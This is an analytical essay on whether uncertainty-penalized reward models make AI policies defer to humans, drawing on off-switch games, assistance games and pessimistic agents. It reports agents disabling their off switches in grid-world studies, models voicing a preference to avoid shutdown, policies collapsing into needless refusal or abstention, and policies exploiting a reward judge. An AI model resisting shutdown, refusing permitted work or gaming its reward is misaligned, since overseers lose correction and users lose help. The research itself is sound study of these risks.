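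People also make systematic mistakes. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an advice-giving assistant that infers a person's biases and reward function together, because a wrong assumption about one can distort the estimate of the other. Real people can't take part in millions of training games, and Shah noted that they differ from one another and change as they learn. A language model is a convenient substitute but may behave differently. Human annotators agreed with 72 of 89 decisions that REVOIR's simulated users made about whether to accept an answer.

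An assistance game also needs a prior over goals. The Minecraft assistant learned what houses look like from a dataset, and the test houses came from the same dataset. It might have been much less helpful to someone building a bridge. For a general assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest learning the prior from a large collection of written tasks, though such descriptions may omit things people care about but rarely mention.

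Each goal then needs a reward. In Minecraft, the program can count correct blocks exactly. For conversations, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a language-model judge that sees the user's true task. They argue that this reduces the incentive to deceive, because the judge could still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the simulated user. However, overoptimization remains possible. The assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, because uncertainty about which task the user has in mind doesn't protect against errors in the score for that task.

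Planning also takes a lot of computation. An optimal assistant would have to update its belief over every possible reward function and consider how each action might change that belief later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games, but only for a finite list of preferences and actions. AssistanceZero could work with a much larger set of goals because its reward is a sum over separate blocks, but the quality of an essay or a medical answer is harder to break into separate parts.

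REVOIR limits the computation needed for planning by considering a few hypotheses and looking only one question ahead. With five hypotheses and five possible questions, simulating one answer for each combination takes 25 replies. Looking two questions ahead in the same way would take 625 more. In the cooking tests, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started work, so it couldn't have made Alice's pie crust while waiting for her to come home.

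## Would a penalized reward make a policy defer?

AssistanceZero and REVOIR build uncertainty about the user's wishes into the assistant itself. Most uncertainty-aware reward models only subtract a penalty from the scores of uncertain responses, and an ordinary policy then trains on the result. Such a policy may avoid uncertain actions, but Russell's uncertain machine also lets a person decide and then acts on the answer.

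### Averaging over reward functions

An agent that is uncertain about its reward function, and can learn nothing more about it, behaves exactly like an agent that is certain the reward function is the average of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for an agent that infers a reward function by watching an expert. The expert's behavior rarely identifies a single reward function. If the expert keeps taking an action that can lead to any of three states, a high reward in any one of them would explain the choice. Ramachandran and Amir therefore computed a posterior over reward functions and looked for the policy that does best on average under it.

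The proof is short. Let d(s) be the number of times that a policy can expect to visit state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value under a reward function R is the sum of d(s)R(s) over all states. The visit counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on R, so

E[Σ d(s)R(s)] = Σ d(s)E[R(s)].

The left side is the policy's average value over the posterior, and the right side is its value under a single reward function, the posterior mean. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. This was convenient for Ramachandran and Amir because they could replace a difficult calculation over the whole posterior with ordinary planning.

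The same argument applies to RLHF. The policy's objective is its expected reward minus a KL penalty. Averaging over possible rewards replaces each response's reward with its mean and leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

A posterior can still affect the decision by changing the mean. In the five-value example from the off-switch game, the action is worth 3, 2, 2, 1 or −6 with equal probability. The most likely value is 2, but the mean is 0.4. If a safe alternative is worth 1, an agent that relies on the most likely value will act, while an agent that uses the mean will take the alternative. An agent that is sure the action is worth 0.4 will also take the alternative, so the spread of the posterior has no effect on the choice beyond its effect on the mean.

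The proof breaks down if the agent can learn more before it finishes. Later events then depend on evidence about R, so the visit counts vary with R and the two can no longer be averaged separately. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built around this exception, a rational human allows the action in four of the five cases. If lightning instead blocked the action one time in five, regardless of its value, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Waiting for the human is worth 1.6, and the extra 1.28 is the covariance between the human's choice and the action's value.

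### One number for five values

A penalty changes the policy's behavior because it replaces the mean reward with a lower value. But the policy still receives a single number for each response, even when the penalty shifts during training, as Sun and colleagues' penalty does because it compares each response with recent ones.

For the five values, the main rules give these scores:

| Rule | Score for acting | Best choice if declining is worth 0 |
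|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | Act |
| Worst case | −6 | Decline |
| Mean minus half the variance | −4.92 | Decline |
| Exact cautious formula with b = 1 | −4.39 | Decline |

The last row uses the formula from which Hahami and colleagues derived the other three rules. The variance of the five values is 10.64, so under a variance penalty the policy acts when λ is below about 0.038 and declines when λ is above it. Declining avoids the possible loss of 6 but gives up all the possible gains. No value of λ makes the policy consult anyone, although consulting a rational human is worth 1.6.

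*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that machine learning models that ignore uncertainty risk producing systems that disable their own off switches. But in its theorem, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to an imperfect human, so adding uncertainty to the reward model doesn't guarantee deference.

### How a question gets its score

A reward model scores a question from the policy like any other response, based on whether raters liked similar questions. The penalty adds no credit for what the policy could do with the answer.

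Suppose a starting policy acts 50% of the time, declines 49% of the time and asks a question 1% of the time. Acting scores −4.92, and declining and asking both score 0. With a KL weight of 1, the best policy almost never acts. It asks about 2% of the time, but only because declining and asking share the probability that acting lost. If asking scored 1.6, the value of consulting, the policy would ask about 9% of the time. Lowering the KL weight to 0.1 would then raise that to more than 99.9%. If asking still scored 0, the lower weight would leave it at about 2%.

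A penalty might still produce well-timed questions if raters liked questions in general. Suppose every reward model scores a question at 0.3. The policy will then ask whenever the penalized score of acting falls below 0.3, which happens more often when the models disagree. Here is how that compares with the actual value of asking for three actions, each with five equally likely values:

| Action | Possible values | Mean | Mean − half the variance | Wait for a rational human |
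|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3, 2, 2, 1, −6 | 0.4 | −4.92 | 1.6 |
| Windfall | 11, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −5 | 3 |
| Small stakes | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The policy would ask about all three actions. Asking makes sense for the risky action and, if questions have almost no downside, for the low-stakes one. It can't improve the decision about the windfall, which is good whatever its exact value. The policy would also ask before an action with a known value of 0.2. If raters disliked questions and the models scored them at −0.5, the policy would ask about none of the three and would decline the windfall.

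Asking a question is useful only if some of the possible values would change the decision, but variance measures only how far apart those values are. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that can refer a case to an expert. The best rule refers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. These are not necessarily the cases where the model is most uncertain.

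Experiments show that a model's use of "I don't know" depends strongly on how that answer is rewarded relative to an attempt. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with a reward of r for a correct answer and b for "I don't know". The model initially got 70.1% of the training problems right, so the expected reward for an attempt was about 0.701r. The training algorithm reinforces responses that receive a higher reward than the average for the same problem, which should favor attempts when 0.701r is greater than b. No run above that threshold collapsed into mostly saying "I don't know". When the expected reward for an attempt was low enough relative to b, every run collapsed, and the model ended up answering at most 20% of the test problems.

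With r = 1, the policy is predicted to switch from answering to abstaining when the reward for "I don't know" reaches about 0.70. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty of 0.2 from every attempt would lower that threshold to about 0.50. A penalty could therefore make a policy abstain more, but whoever sets b would still decide where the switch happens.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for abstaining on questions that do have answers. With no penalty, the model was best at refusing unanswerable questions, but it also refused many answerable ones and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions.

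Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), recent models were told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, allowed to abstain and instructed to maximize their expected score. They should have abstained more as the penalty rose, but their expected scores soon fell below what they would have earned by always abstaining. The paper notes that RLHF can treat abstaining as unhelpful.

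Training can also reward or discourage accepting shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That study used questionnaires, so it measured what models wrote about shutdown rather than what they did when someone tried to stop them.

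### What "off" is worth

The off-switch game sets the value of being off at 0, but a reward model has no such fixed zero. Human comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so "off" has no learned value unless it was one of the responses people compared.

This matters most when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of −1 on each, while shutdown ends the task with no further reward. The agent does better to stop. If 2 is added to every score, the agent expects a total of 10 from continuing, so it does better to keep going. The human data fit both versions equally well, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change any comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

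The choice of zero also decides what a cautious agent does when its reward models disagree. In this invented example, two reward models score the same two responses:

| | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 2 |

If developers shift each model's scores so that stopping is worth 0, continuing scores 2 under one model and −1 under the other. Its worst case is −1, so the policy stops. If they set continuing to 0 instead, stopping scores −2 and 1. Its worst case is −2, so the policy continues. Whenever the models disagree about which of two responses is better, the worst-case rule picks the one whose score is set to 0.

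Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated robot in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) and tried several reference points. If the robot's starting position is assigned a value of zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. Using the average behavior from its training environment worked best in their tests. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes a similar choice for language models. Before taking the lowest score in an ensemble, it subtracts each model's average score for other responses to the same prompt in the dataset. The reference point is therefore a typical response, which will seldom be an offer to stop.

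Developers could make shutdown the reference point by including it among the responses that people compare. A worst-case rule would then favor stopping whenever any reward model scored it higher than continuing. The policy would stop often, but it would do so because developers had chosen that default.

### Pessimism with a safe default

A good default may be enough for some purposes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, and none appears in the training environment. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive through lava when it meets some. The paper's robot instead treats the function as evidence about what the designer wants. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so the robot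 considers a wide range of possible penalties, plans for the worst of them, and goes around the lava.

The same reasoning makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If unknown terrain is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it and gets 0, while a robot that asked first would average 5, minus any reward lost by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to their approach but left them to future work.

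Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent that does ask for help. It continually updates a posterior over models of the world, including the rewards it will receive. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then plans for the worst of them. It can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action.

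To decide whether to call the mentor, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It calls the mentor if the sampled value of the mentor's behavior exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. For example, if the mentor's sampled value is 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the agent calls the mentor 20% of the time.

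The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Imagine a model that matches the real world until such an event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen contradicts this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in its set and expects nothing from causing the event. If the model's prior probability is w, the agent never causes the event before the mentor does with probability at least

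1 − (1 − β)/w.

With w = 1%, a β of 99% guarantees nothing, while a β of 99.99% gives a probability of at least 99%.

The theorem suggests that a pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to disable an off switch. That is a stronger safeguard than an uncertainty penalty provides, but it depends on features that a penalized RLHF policy lacks. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps its posterior while it acts, and its designers gave it the option to call the mentor and a rule for when to do so. They added the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. The probability of calling the mentor falls to zero over time, much as deference fades in the off-switch game. The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include the true one, and the calculations are practical only with very simple sets of models.

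A single penalized number can make an agent leave its off switch alone, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found in a small grid world in *Conservative Agency*. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, but it would be shut down first unless it disabled the switch within two steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent disabled it. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of randomly generated reward functions. For each one, it compares how much reward the agent could collect after an action with how much it could after doing nothing. It adds up the differences, rescales the total and subtracts it from the original reward. The full version of this agent gave up the goal and let itself be shut down.

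Small changes to the penalty reversed this result. When the penalty covered only losses of ability, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on increases what it can achieve compared with being off. The agent also disabled the switch when the penalty was calculated only one step ahead. If the only extra reward were 1 for every step spent switched on, with a discount of 0.996 per step, this penalty would count disabling the switch as a change of 1 instead of 250.

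Turner and colleagues' agent accepts shutdown because avoiding it would change the agent's abilities, not because it learns anything from the switch being pressed, so it would leave the switch alone even if lightning controlled the switch. Other designs also aim to make agents accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *The Veto Variable* mentions a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such agents might be safer than one that defers only while it is uncertain, but they wouldn't necessarily ask what people want.

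### Retraining after mistakes

The policy is optimized as if its score were final, but developers can supply some of the learning it lacks. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which designers choose a reward, watch how the agent behaves and correct the reward. RLHF can work the same way if developers collect new comparisons and retrain.

Suppose the risky action comes up ten times with the same unknown value, people can judge it after seeing it once, and developers retrain the policy immediately. Acting the first time is worth 0.4 on average, and each later round is worth 1.6 because the retrained policy acts only if the action is good. The total is 14.8, compared with 16 for asking a rational human every time. When mistakes are frequent and easy to undo, retraining can recover most of the value of deference.

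A penalty can hinder this learning. A policy that always declines the risky action produces no examples for people to judge, so after ten rounds it has earned 0 and the reward models still disagree. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* also warns that too much pessimism makes training exclude good policies because it underestimates their value. Methods that choose comparisons by disagreement collect judgments on the responses that a penalty discourages. Developers could combine the two by collecting comparisons from an unpenalized policy in a test environment and releasing only the penalized one.

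Retraining comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before its designers can fix the reward. Retraining also requires the agent to allow the correction, which is the behavior deference was meant to provide.

### What the trained policy might learn

A policy could also learn to reason about what people want without being designed to. The trained Minecraft assistant still responded to its partner's actions when the team turned off its search, and training on simulated conversations has taught language models to ask useful questions. A reward model reads the whole conversation, so it can learn that a reply should respect a user's earlier refusal. If the policy trains on enough conversations with such refusals, inferring the user's wishes may be an efficient way to score well.

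Rohin Shah, who had argued for assistance games over separate reward learning, doubts that developers can count on this. In his view, deep learning searches for a program that does well on the training objective, and the intelligence is in that program rather than in the search. To provide the safety benefits of an assistance game, the program itself would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn from their behavior. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some reason like an assistant.

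Two policies might both ask before deleting files, one because it is unsure which files the user needs and the other because it has learned to ask whenever a request contains the word "delete". If every training example that calls for a question contains that word, both get the same reward, with or without an uncertainty penalty. When a user later asks them to "free up some space", the first policy asks and the second may delete the files without asking. More varied training would remove this shortcut but could leave others.

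Shah's argument implies that a high reward, even from a reward model with well-calibrated uncertainty, is weak evidence about why a policy asks questions. It doesn't show that training will produce the wrong program. A program that tracks people's wishes might be simpler than a long list of shortcuts, and a more capable model might be more likely to find it. Shah thought assistance games would be more promising if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search, where designers could build the uncertainty in.

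### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on an uncertainty-penalized reward and then measured how often it asks questions, abstains or accepts shutdown. Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues and most of those who followed them measured gold rewards or win rates. The grid world with the off switch is the closest test of shutdown, but its penalty didn't come from uncertainty about human preferences. The abstention experiments changed the reward for answering "I don't know", but they didn't use a reward model's uncertainty.

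Such an experiment might not even produce a more hesitant policy. Sun and colleagues designed their penalty to keep the policy among responses the reward model can score confidently. If a reward model scored helpful answers confidently but refusals of harmless requests less confidently, such a penalty would make those refusals rarer.

A direct test could use tasks like the risky action and the windfall, where the reward models disagree about equally but only the risky action calls for a human decision. Researchers would train one policy with the penalty and one without, using the same comparisons, and have a person answer any questions the policies ask. If the penalty produces only caution, the penalized policy should decline both kinds of task more often. If it produces deference, that policy should ask mainly about the risky tasks, go ahead when the person agrees and stop when the person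 refuses.
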